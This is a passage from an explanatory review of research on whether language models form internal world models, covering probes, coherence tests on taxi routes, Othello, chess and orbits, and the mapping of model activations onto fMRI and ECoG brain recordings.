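Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that prompting can partly overcome this failure. They put up to 32 solved problems before the question, each with its own walk, examples of the two-step rule and an answer. The words were names of fruit, and their places on the grid changed between problems, so a model could not copy an answer. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families. It rose even when the solved problems used a different kind of graph from the question.

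Probes could reconstruct the graph equally well with and without the demonstrations, so a better map can't explain the improvement. To test whether demonstrations made the models use the map more, Matsutani and colleagues removed the directions that encoded it from the activations of three Qwen3 models on five graphs. They then removed random directions for comparison. Removing the map did more damage than removing random directions in only one of the 15 combinations of model and graph without demonstrations, but in nine with 16 demonstrations.

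This is modest evidence. The gap widened in all 15 combinations, significantly in 12, but much of the change came from the random removals, which always did less damage when the prompt contained demonstrations. Removing the map did more damage with demonstrations than without them in only eight combinations.

Models can also narrow down the answer by elimination. On the 4 × 4 grid, the six examples and the question use 13 of the 16 words, and the answer is always one of the other three. A model that learns from the examples never to repeat a word can therefore guess correctly a third of the time without using the walk. The Qwen3 models were nearly as accurate when Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the question, which suggests that most of their improvement came from elimination.

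Newer and larger models gained more than elimination can explain. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy when given 32 demonstrations. Shuffling the walk clearly lowered its accuracy. The failure that Lepori and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed limit of language models. GPT-6.1-Terra's weights are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it uses a map like the one in the Qwen3 models.

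### Pulleys, mazes and simulated shops

Behavioural tests are the only option for such closed models. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) used a test from research on how people reason about machines. They described pulley systems in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, and asked models for the mechanical advantage. A mechanical advantage of 2 means that a person needs half the force to lift a weight but has to pull twice as much rope.

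Four models (versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus) gave the exact value in 23% to 26% of trials, compared with 20% expected from guessing among the five possible values. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys and were mostly unaffected by irrelevant details such as rope thickness. Counting pulleys is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it fails when a pulley only redirects the rope.

Robertson and Wolff then paired each working system with a useless one that had the same number of parts. When the useless system's parts were scattered at random, the models picked the working one 81% of the time. When its parts were connected but transferred no force to the weight, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus picked the working system 51% of the time, no better than chance. The models could apparently recognize scattered parts but not work out whether the rope transferred force to the weight. These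 models date from 2023 and 2024, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) tested somewhat newer models on mazes. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80–86% of small mazes when the prompt listed which cells were connected, but only 16–34% when the prompt showed the maze as a grid. Someone with a mental map of the maze could solve it from either description. However, Gemini may have misread the grid and so never had the right maze to represent. The paper also tested GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. All four models are small or inexpensive by the standards of late 2026.

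The pulleys and mazes don't change while the model answers. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict how a situation changes, which is the simulator sense of a world model. In its text environments, an agent types an action and the program describes the result. The model had to predict the exact description and whether the agent had completed its task.

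| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training on the environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (adventure game) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |

Exact matching probably understates what Claude could predict, because it counts a correct description in different words as wrong. Training teaches the wording as well as the rules, but Qwen2.5-7B did not just memorise particular rooms. In ALFWorld, agents succeeded about as often in its simulation as in the real environment, even with new layouts and new types of room. This is not an emergent world model in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, because the model was trained to write out the next state.

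To test whether small errors accumulate over many steps, Li, Wang and colleagues let agents choose whole sequences of actions inside Qwen's simulation, then replayed those actions in the real environment. On average, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as actions chosen in the real environment for ALFWorld, 91% for SciWorld, 92% for TextWorld and 67% for WebShop. The model could learn the rules of a household but could not predict which products a WebShop search would return. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, the WebShop figure for an agent running on GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

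## Does good prediction require a coherent model of the domain?

Othello-GPT represents the board because the legal moves depend on it. More generally, a model that predicts perfectly must respond to every difference between past sequences that affects what comes next. But no real model predicts perfectly, and some predict very well despite being inconsistent about the domain.

### What a perfect predictor must distinguish

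Call the tokens so far a history. Two histories, *h* and *h*′, are equivalent if every possible continuation has the same probability after both:

*P*(continuation | *h*) = *P*(continuation | *h*′)

Two histories belong to the same class if everything that could come next is equally likely after both. A model that makes the same predictions after histories from different classes must be wrong about at least one of them, but it can ignore differences between histories in the same class. In Othello with random moves, for example, two orders of play belong to the same class if they lead to the same board with the same player to move.

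The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, covers the case where it matters only whether a continuation is legal, not how probable it is. It concerns finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that change state with each token they read. If we group histories by which continuations are legal after them, each group corresponds to one state of the smallest automaton that accepts exactly the legal sequences. For any two states of that automaton, therefore, at least one continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other.

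That continuation may be longer than one token. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) describe a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. Suppose an observer sees two digits without knowing where in the cycle they fall. After "01", the random digit must come next. After "10", either the 0 was random and another 0 comes next, or the 1 was random and another 1 comes next. The next digit is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either pair. But if it is 0, the digit after that must be 0 for the first pair ("0100") and 1 for the second ("1001"). An observer who forgot which pair they saw would predict the next digit just as well, but the one after it less well.

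This argument applies most directly to recurrent networks, which carry a single summary of the past forward. Transformers, the attention-based networks behind the GPT models, can look back at earlier tokens instead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on the next token therefore does not guarantee that a transformer's activations at any one position summarise the past. The transformer's predictions over a whole text must still be consistent with the classes, but it might not compute the relevant class until a prediction depends on it.

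### Belief states in the activations

The observer who has seen "10" cannot know the position in the cycle, only that two positions are equally likely. A belief state is a set of probabilities like this, one for each hidden state of the process. Write the belief state as a row of numbers, η, and let *T*⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the process, when in state *i*, emits token *x* and moves to state *j*. After token *x*, the new belief state is

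η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / sum of the entries of η*T*⁽ˣ⁾

In the example, the three states are "0 comes next", "1 comes next" and "a random digit comes next". The observer first assigns them probabilities of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), then updates these to (1/3, 0, 2/3) after seeing a 1, and to (1/2, 1/2, 0) if the next digit is a 0.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and used linear regression to look for the belief states in their activations. One process has three hidden states. Its belief states are points in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state, and together the points form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 activations at the last layer reproduced this fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre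 of the triangle.

A second process emits two random digits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next digit. The distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched the distances between the belief states (*R*² = 0.95) much better than those between the next-digit probabilities (*R*² = 0.31). So the transformer kept distinctions that do not affect the next-digit probabilities. The full arrangement appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all layers.

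These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. The researchers did not change the activations to test whether the transformers used the belief states. The theory does not require a linear arrangement, and a hand-built transformer solves the second task perfectly without one, so the linearity is a finding about what training produces. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the same arrangement occurs in recurrent networks.

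A large domain can have too many joint states for a network to store a probability for each. Ten independent variables with three values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, far more than the number of activations per token at a layer. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that a network can instead store a separate belief about each variable. Each belief needs only two dimensions, because its three probabilities sum to 1, so all ten variables fit in 20 dimensions. This factored representation loses no information as long as the variables are independent given the history.

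Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, ran the test on text closer to real language. Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the documents alone. A linear probe on this transformer identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer given the ring and Gemma's exact probabilities. The probe's *R*² for the ideal observer's full belief state was 0.49.

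Most of this score does not depend on the ring. A second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. It could recognise the active direction from recent words, but its training text had no ring to learn. The difference of 0.08 is better evidence than the score itself that the first transformer had learned how the hidden state changes. The two transformers were indistinguishable on text before the first change of direction, where knowing the ring cannot help.

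### When ignoring the state costs almost nothing

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model has recovered the whole automaton if it predicts exactly which tokens can come next after every legal history. The paper also shows that there is no similar guarantee for a model that is nearly always right.

Their example is a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column, so the state is the number of discs in each column. A model could ignore the board and always give each column a probability of 1/7. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so there are 1,001⁷ states, and no column is full in 1,000⁷ of them. Every move the model predicts is therefore legal in (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3%, of all states.

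Testing longer continuations can show whether a model distinguishes states that allow the same next moves. Suppose two boards differ only in the first column, which can hold 1,000 discs and contains 990 on one board and 10 on the other. The same next moves are legal on both. The shortest sequence that distinguishes them is 11 consecutive moves in the first column, which is legal only on the second board.

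Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1%. The *compression* test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The *distinction* test uses two histories that lead to different states and looks at the shortest continuations that tell them apart. Recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after the first history but not the second. Precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that truly distinguish the two states. The model that ignores the board has a recall of zero because it accepts every continuation after every history.

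### A street map of Manhattan

The researchers applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes. Each sequence gives a starting point and a destination in Manhattan, followed by directions such as "north" or "east". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, or random walks.

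| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection decoded by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first model also navigated well, since 97% of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible. It met the standards of most studies of world models, because it made legal moves and a probe could decode its location. Yet when two routes brought it to the same intersection with the same destination, its predictions of where it could go next usually differed.

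Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map implied by the routes that the random-walk model generated. Their algorithm used real streets wherever possible and added a new one only when a route required it. The resulting map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. Occasional errors in the routes do not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one.

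The incoherence had practical consequences. In another test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, as if the driver had met a roadblock. The next table shows how often the model still completed a valid route.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
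| Altered shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Random walks pass through intersections in many more ways than shortest paths do, so training on them provides examples of what happens after an odd turn. The random-walk model also had a larger network and far more training data, with 91 million sequences compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-path model. But a model with the same large network, trained on 31 million altered shortest paths, did as badly as the smaller shortest-path model, so the kind of route probably matters most. The pattern was the same in Othello, where the model trained on random games did well on both tests and coped with imposed moves, while the one trained on championship games failed.

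Large language models had similar trouble with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored 0.21 on compression when different clues left the same seatings open. The eight models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, had compression scores between 0.08 and 0.53.

### Orbits without gravity

A model could pass such tests in its own domain without learning anything it can apply elsewhere. Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Newton's laws also gave the forces on it and explained other kinds of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer is more like Kepler or Newton. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions with an *R*² above 0.9999.

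Their test examines what a model learns from a little new data. For Othello, the researchers label every possible board 0 or 1 at random and train the model further on a few labelled games. If the model represents games as boards, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, whatever the labelling. They repeat this with many random labellings. For the planets, the new tasks were functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine all future motion in Newtonian mechanics. The transformer often generalised similarly across very different states and differently across similar ones.

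They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then used a program to search for a short formula that summarised the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
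| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of the five laws do not include the distance *r*. The transformer may not compute any of these formulas, since the program returns its best guess even when the predictions follow no law. But the program did recover the true law from a comparison model that was given the true state.

On Othello, pretraining gave a transformer no advantage. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pretrained model scored 0.70 for treating games with the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while a copy that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. When Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello model to output the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. The models tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves as the same board. A perfect predictor cannot do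 this, but a very good one can while losing little accuracy. These results are compatible with the earlier experiments that edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, because a network can use a representation to choose moves without relying on it when it learns something new.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) replied that the orbit model failed for specific, fixable reasons. Each coordinate had been divided into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an *R*² of only 0.86, which was too imprecise for working out distances. In a simpler simulation with one planet, they used the coordinates themselves as inputs. They also added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to correct its own small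 errors.

What the new model learned depended on how many past positions it received. With 100, probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The model given 100 positions used a method like Kepler's, fitting a curve to the orbit, and it also predicted better because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. So a network that fails a test for Newton's laws may still have a coherent model of another kind.

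This answers only part of the original criticism. Liu and colleagues used probes and did not test whether either model could apply what it had learned to new tasks. The force is also relatively easy to find in a network that takes two positions as input. For short time steps, it is roughly proportional to the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one, which is a simple combination of the network's output and inputs.

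### Chess against an adversary

Averages over sampled histories can miss rare failures. To find them, Balogh and Jelasity had an adversary play White against their chess models, discussed earlier in connection with probes. It always picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. The adversary wins if the model makes an illegal move or declares the game over too early.

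None of the 24 models always replied legally. In ordinary games, 99.9% of the moves by a model trained on 10 million random games were legal, but the adversary beat it in 97% of games. Fewer than half of these defeats (44.5% of all games) involved an illegal move, and the rest were false endings. Attacked games lasted longer when models had trained on more random games, averaging 21 moves after the opening with 500,000 training games, 28 with 2 million and 52 with 10 million.

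The model trained on 16 million human games failed much less often, in about 39% of games, when the attacks started from openings in its training data. The rate rose to 67% after 20 random opening moves and to 86% after 60. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model had looked reliable because it steered games towards familiar positions, and that it had not learned the rules in general. These figures probably overstate how poorly it learned the rules, since 70% of the human games ended early, usually by resignation. When the model played itself, with White's errors corrected, it failed in 29% of games but made an illegal move in only 3%.

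Changing the training objective had mixed effects. Some models learned to spread probability evenly over all legal moves instead of predicting the one move that a player made. For models trained on 10 million random games, this lengthened attacked games from 52 moves to 81. But many of these models failed as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data, so almost all of them still lost. The number of moves played should not affect a model that works from the position on the board. Also training the models to output the board made little difference.

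### Do the tests ask too much?

Balogh and Jelasity note that, by a 1967 theorem, no method can learn every language of even a simple class exactly from examples alone. Learning to produce only legal sequences is possible in theory, so they test only for that. This is a weaker standard than learning the language exactly, because a model could meet it by learning only one legal move in each position.

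They also object to the threshold in the taxi study. In the compression test, if a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another, the model counts as inconsistent, and one such turn reduces the score for that pair of routes to zero.

The tests also compare the model with a map of all legal turns, which the training data do not always describe. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give zero probability to a legal turn that lengthens the route, and so would score badly on distinction recall. When street lengths are randomly altered, the route so far contains clues about which streets are slow, so two routes to the same corner can justify different predictions. Part of the low compression score for the model trained on those routes may therefore reflect correct behaviour.

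These objections do not explain all the results. On unaltered shortest paths, the best way to continue depends only on the current corner and the destination, yet the compression score was still only 0.10. The detour test uses no threshold, and getting lost after one detour indicates a poor map by any ordinary standard.

### Training for coherence

Part of the problem was too little training. The original random-walk model was trained for one pass over its data. When Teoh and colleagues trained a transformer for six passes over the same data, compression rose from 0.50 to 0.65. With detours at 75% of turns, the share of routes that were valid rose from 74% to 85%.

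Another remedy is to train a model to predict several tokens ahead. Histories with the same next-token predictions may differ in their predictions for later tokens, so this should reward the model for distinguishing them. In the same experiment, predicting eight tokens ahead raised the detour score to 95% but left compression at 0.64.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to predict several steps ahead can teach it shortcuts that never occur in the training data. For example, if the data contain the routes A–C–E and B–D–E, training a small linear model to predict two steps ahead also strengthens the step from A to D, because C and D both lead to E. In transformers trained on artificial street networks, predicting four steps ahead instead of one raised the probability of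 such a shortcut from about 0.00002 to 0.0001. On Manhattan's shortest paths, predicting several steps ahead improved compression from 0.108 to at most 0.119. Compression reached 0.143 when the predicted activations were also trained to match those the model computes when it follows the real route.

Teoh and colleagues similarly trained a transformer to predict its own next activations from its current ones and the next token. They prove that if it does this perfectly, and also predicts the next token perfectly, its activations must form a belief state, meaning they contain everything about the past that matters for the future. This is because one can predict a token from the activations, use it to update them, and repeat to the end of the text. The transformer therefore has to summarise the past in its activations. On the random walks, compression rose to 0.71 and the detour score to 95%.

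On ordinary text the benefit was much smaller. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web pages, the best version averaged 59.2% on eight language benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for standard training, but it was slightly worse at predicting the next token.

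## How are a model's activations mapped onto brain recordings?

The tests described so far compare a model with something researchers can specify completely, such as an Othello board or a street map. Researchers can't fully specify what a person understands while listening to a story, but they can record the listener's brain activity and measure how much the recordings have in common with a model's activations for the same story. They usually do this with an encoding model, a regression that predicts the brain responses from the activations.

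### One fMRI encoding model, step by step

*A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* (LeBel, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) provides recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 autobiographical stories from a podcast, about six hours in total. The scanner took an image of the brain every two seconds, with one number for each voxel (here a cube 2.6 mm wide). *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) used such recordings from seven participants to fit encoding models for Llama-2-7B, following a typical procedure.

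The researchers first ran the transcripts through Llama-2-7B. For each word, they gave the model at least the 256 preceding words, when the story had that many, and saved the activations at layer 15 of 32, which gave 4,096 numbers per word.

The words then have to match the scans in time. A speaker says about six words in the two seconds between images. LeBel and colleagues use a filter that spreads each word smoothly over nearby scans, so a word exactly on the boundary between two scans contributes equally to both. Averaging the activations for the six words would instead count each word towards only one scan, even if it fell right next to a boundary. The filter assumes that the brain's responses to separate words add up. Researchers who show people one written sentence at a time can instead average the activations over each sentence and pair them with the response to that sentence.

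The fMRI signal also lags behind the stimulus. It peaks about six seconds later, according to *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)* (Toneva and Wehbe, 2019). Kolling and Toneva therefore gave the regression four copies of the activations, delayed by about 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. To predict the scan at 30 seconds, the regression uses the activations for words spoken around 28, 26, 24 and 22 seconds. Each copy has its own weights, so the regression can fit voxels that respond early or late. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) shows that such delays improve predictions. The best range depends on the recordings. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026) used delays from 2 to 9 seconds for recordings with a scan every second.

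Researchers fit one ridge regression per voxel, just as they would fit a probe for latitude. With four copies of 4,096 activations, each regression has 16,384 weights. A typical dataset has 9,189 training scans and roughly 90,000 voxels per person (Antonello and Huth, 2024, *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*). Each regression would have more weights than scans, so the ridge penalty is essential. Researchers usually choose its strength separately for each voxel.

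Finally, researchers use the fitted weights to predict the responses to a story left out of the training data. The score for a voxel is the correlation over time between the predicted and recorded signals. Researchers call this score neural predictivity, brain score or brain alignment.

Correlation can be high even when *R*² is low, because correlation ignores the size of the predicted changes. If a voxel's responses are −2, 0 and 2 and the predictions are −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the correlation is 1 but *R*² is only 0.19. This matters for ridge regression because a strong penalty shrinks the predictions.

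Neighbouring scans are similar, so unrelated signals can correlate by chance more often than a standard test assumes. To test whether a score is above chance, LeBel and colleagues shuffle the recorded signal many times in blocks of ten scans and recompute the correlation each time. The choice of test data also matters because a randomly chosen scan, unlike one from an unseen story, has close neighbours in the training set.

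### A separate fit for each moment in ECoG

ECoG does not depend on blood flow, so ECoG studies do not need delayed copies of the activations. They can instead measure when the activations best predict the signal.

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) recorded nine patients with epilepsy as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They measured signal power between 70 and 200 Hz, which tracks how strongly nearby neurons fire. For each electrode, they fitted a separate regression at each of 161 lags, spaced 25 milliseconds apart, from two seconds before a word starts to two seconds after. At a lag of 200 milliseconds, for example, the regression uses each word's vector to predict the average signal in a 200-millisecond window around the point 200 milliseconds after the word starts. Each data point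 is therefore a word instead of a scan. With 160 responsive electrodes, this makes 25,760 regressions.

For each electrode, a curve shows how well the word vectors predict the signal at each lag. With static embeddings, the average curve peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began. Lags before zero test whether the signal already reflects a word the listener has not yet heard. The timing is slightly blurred because processing the raw signal can make activity appear up to 93 milliseconds early, and the averaging window adds to this.

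Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) point out in *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* that when recordings are aligned to the start of each word, the same lag can fall in the middle of a long word but after the end of a short one. They suggest aligning to the centre of each word as a compromise. At about three words a second, the four-second range covers roughly a dozen words, so the signal at a long lag also contains responses to neighbouring words.

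### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of the brain would not predict these recordings perfectly. If a person hears the same story twice, the two recordings differ because of head movement, wandering attention and noise in the scanner. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach on such data.

Researchers can estimate the highest correlation a model could reach by playing the test story several times and averaging the brain recordings. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, had ten recordings of responses to their test story. Suppose that in one voxel the part of the response that repeats has a variance of 1, and each hearing adds noise with a variance of 30. Averaging ten hearings cuts the noise variance to 3, so the total variance is 4, and a quarter of it is explainable. A model that predicted the repeating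 part exactly would have a correlation of √(1/4) = 0.50 with the average.

Nobody can observe the two parts separately, but researchers can average five of the hearings, average the other five, and correlate the results. Each half has a noise variance of 6, so the expected correlation between them is *c* = 1/(1 + 6), or about 0.14. The formula that LeBel and colleagues use is, for positive *c*, equivalent to

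ceiling = √(2*c* / (1 + *c*))

which gives 0.50, as it should.

Now suppose that an encoding model reaches a correlation of 0.30 in this voxel. A paper could report this in three ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all variance | 0.30² | 9% |
| Share of the ceiling | 0.30 / 0.50 | 60% |
| Share of explainable variance | 0.30² / 0.50² | 36% |

The largest figure is easy to misread as meaning that the model explains more than half of brain activity. The smallest makes the model look worse than it is, because three quarters of the variance is noise. Raw correlations also depend on the number of hearings. With one hearing, the ceiling would be √(1/31), or 0.18, and the same encoding model should score about 0.11 instead of 0.30.

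Kolling and Toneva report squared correlations, which averaged 0.039 across the brain for Llama-2-7B. They included only voxels with a ceiling above 0.4, so at least 16% of the variance in each voxel was explainable. The model therefore accounted for at most about a quarter of the explainable variance.

The ceiling is an estimate, and dividing by it can produce impossible results. If a noisy voxel has an estimated ceiling of 0.10 and the model scores 0.15, the model reaches 150% of the ceiling. To limit this, LeBel and colleagues never divide by less than 0.3, which would lower the figure here to 50%. Leaving out noisy voxels, as Kolling and Toneva did, also helps, but the average then describes only the remaining voxels.

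Some studies estimate a different kind of ceiling by predicting one person's responses from those of other people. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) did this with five participants who had read the same sentences, then extrapolated to an infinite number of participants. The resulting ceiling was a correlation of 0.32, so a model that reached it would score 100% while explaining only about 10% of the variance in the recordings. This kind of ceiling also excludes responses that are repeatable in one person but absent in others. An encoding model fitted to that person could predict them, so a score above the ceiling is not necessarily an error.

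### What the linear map can ignore

Encoding models are usually linear for the same reason that probes are, but a linear map can still combine activations, weight some more than others, and leave out those that don't help predict the brain recordings. The following invented example has four sentences, two activations and one voxel.

| Sentence | Activations | Activations after rotation by 45° | Voxel response |
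|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | 2 |
| B | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | 0 |
| C | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 0 |
| D | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) | −2 |

The voxel's response is the sum of the two activations, so a regression with weights (1, 1) predicts it perfectly. After the rotation, the weights (1.41, 0) give the same predictions. The squared weights add up to 2 in both cases, so the ridge penalty is the same too.

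This holds for any rotation *R*. Rotating both the activations and the weights changes neither their dot product, *Rw* · *Rh* = *w* · *h*, nor the length of *w*. The best fit to the rotated activations therefore makes the same predictions as the best fit to the originals. In practice the predictions can differ slightly, because many researchers rescale each activation to the same variance before fitting, and rescaling after a rotation changes the relative sizes of the dimensions.

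Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how far apart each pair of sentences is in the model's activations and in the brain responses, then correlates the two lists of distances, without any fitting. In the example, the model places B and C as far apart as A and D, at a distance of 2.83, and all other pairs at a distance of 2. In the voxel, A and D are 4 apart, B and C are identical, and all other pairs are 2 apart. The correlation between the two lists is zero, although the regression was perfect. The difference between the two activations has no effect on the voxel, so the regression could ignore it, but RSA counts it as a mismatch. (Real studies compare patterns across many voxels instead of using just one.) Like regression, RSA with ordinary distances gives the same result after a rotation, because rotating points does not change the distances between them.

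Matching single activations to single voxels is stricter. Each activation has a correlation of 0.71 with the voxel before the rotation, and the first has a correlation of 1 after it. This method can therefore test whether a model's individual activations correlate with brain responses or only their combinations do.

### Rotating twelve language models

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 12 language models with up to 3 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Pythia. They used fMRI recordings of the language network in nine people who had read short passages in one or both of two experiments, which contained 384 and 243 sentences. For each voxel, they found the single activation that correlated most strongly with it on some of the passages, then measured that correlation on the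 others.

The average correlation was 0.065 in the first experiment and 0.071 in the second. Randomly rotating the activations lowered it to 0.054 and 0.052, drops of about 17% and 27%. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments. If the individual activations were arbitrary, a random rotation should have made no difference on average.

These correlations are very low, partly because the recordings are noisy. They come from the most reliable fifth of the voxels, but even there, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.089 in the first experiment and 0.131 in the second. The drops are only one or two hundredths, so their sizes are less certain than their direction.

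De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation of the activations that best matched the voxels. Across all the selected language-network voxels, including the less reliable ones, this rotation scored 0.057 and 0.067 on held-out passages, compared with 0.044 and 0.047 for the original activations and 0.037 and 0.036 for random rotations. They call the original activations "partially canonical" because a single activation matches a voxel better than an arbitrary mixture of activations does, but not as well as an optimized mixture.

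The advantage of single activations over random mixtures seems to come mostly from training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data, single activations matched hardly any better than random mixtures before training, and the gap grew as training went on. Ordinary encoding models cannot detect this kind of agreement, because their fit stays the same when the activations are rotated. High neural predictivity therefore leaves open whether a model and a brain divide up the information in the same way.

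### What a positive score establishes

If an encoding model predicts new brain responses better than chance, the activations carry some information that varies with those responses, but the score does not identify that information. In a vision study by Dupré la Tour and colleagues, people watched silent film clips while researchers recorded their brain activity. Labels for the objects and actions in each clip predicted responses even in early visual areas, which respond to simple features such as motion, because certain objects and actions tend to occur with certain kinds of motion. When the researchers added measurements of motion to the regression, the labels contributed only in areas that respond to categories such as faces and bodies.

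Stories have the same problem, because a brain response may vary with the grammar or the narrator's speed as well as with the situation described. For this reason, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating high neural predictivity as evidence that a model shares theoretically interesting properties with the brain.

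## How well do language models predict brain responses?

Researchers could predict some brain responses from word statistics long before large language models existed. *Predicting human brain activity associated with the meanings of nouns* (Mitchell et al., 2008) described each noun by how often it occurs with each of 25 verbs, such as "eat" and "push", and used these 25 numbers to predict fMRI responses to nouns outside the training data. For pairs of held-out nouns, the predictions matched each noun to the right brain image 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex* (Huth et al., 2016) extended the approach to people listening to stories, using one static vector for each word. Word associations are therefore enough to score above chance, so a language model should be tested on how much it adds to them.

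### Forty-three models and three sets of recordings

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) made the first large comparison, covering 43 models that ranged from static embeddings such as GloVe to transformers such as BERT and GPT-2. For each model, they fitted encoding models to 80% of the sentences or story fragments, tested them on the rest, and reported the score of the best layer. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured responses, divided by a noise ceiling based on other people's responses.

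GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2 (2019), did best overall. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the ceilings and the corrected scores.

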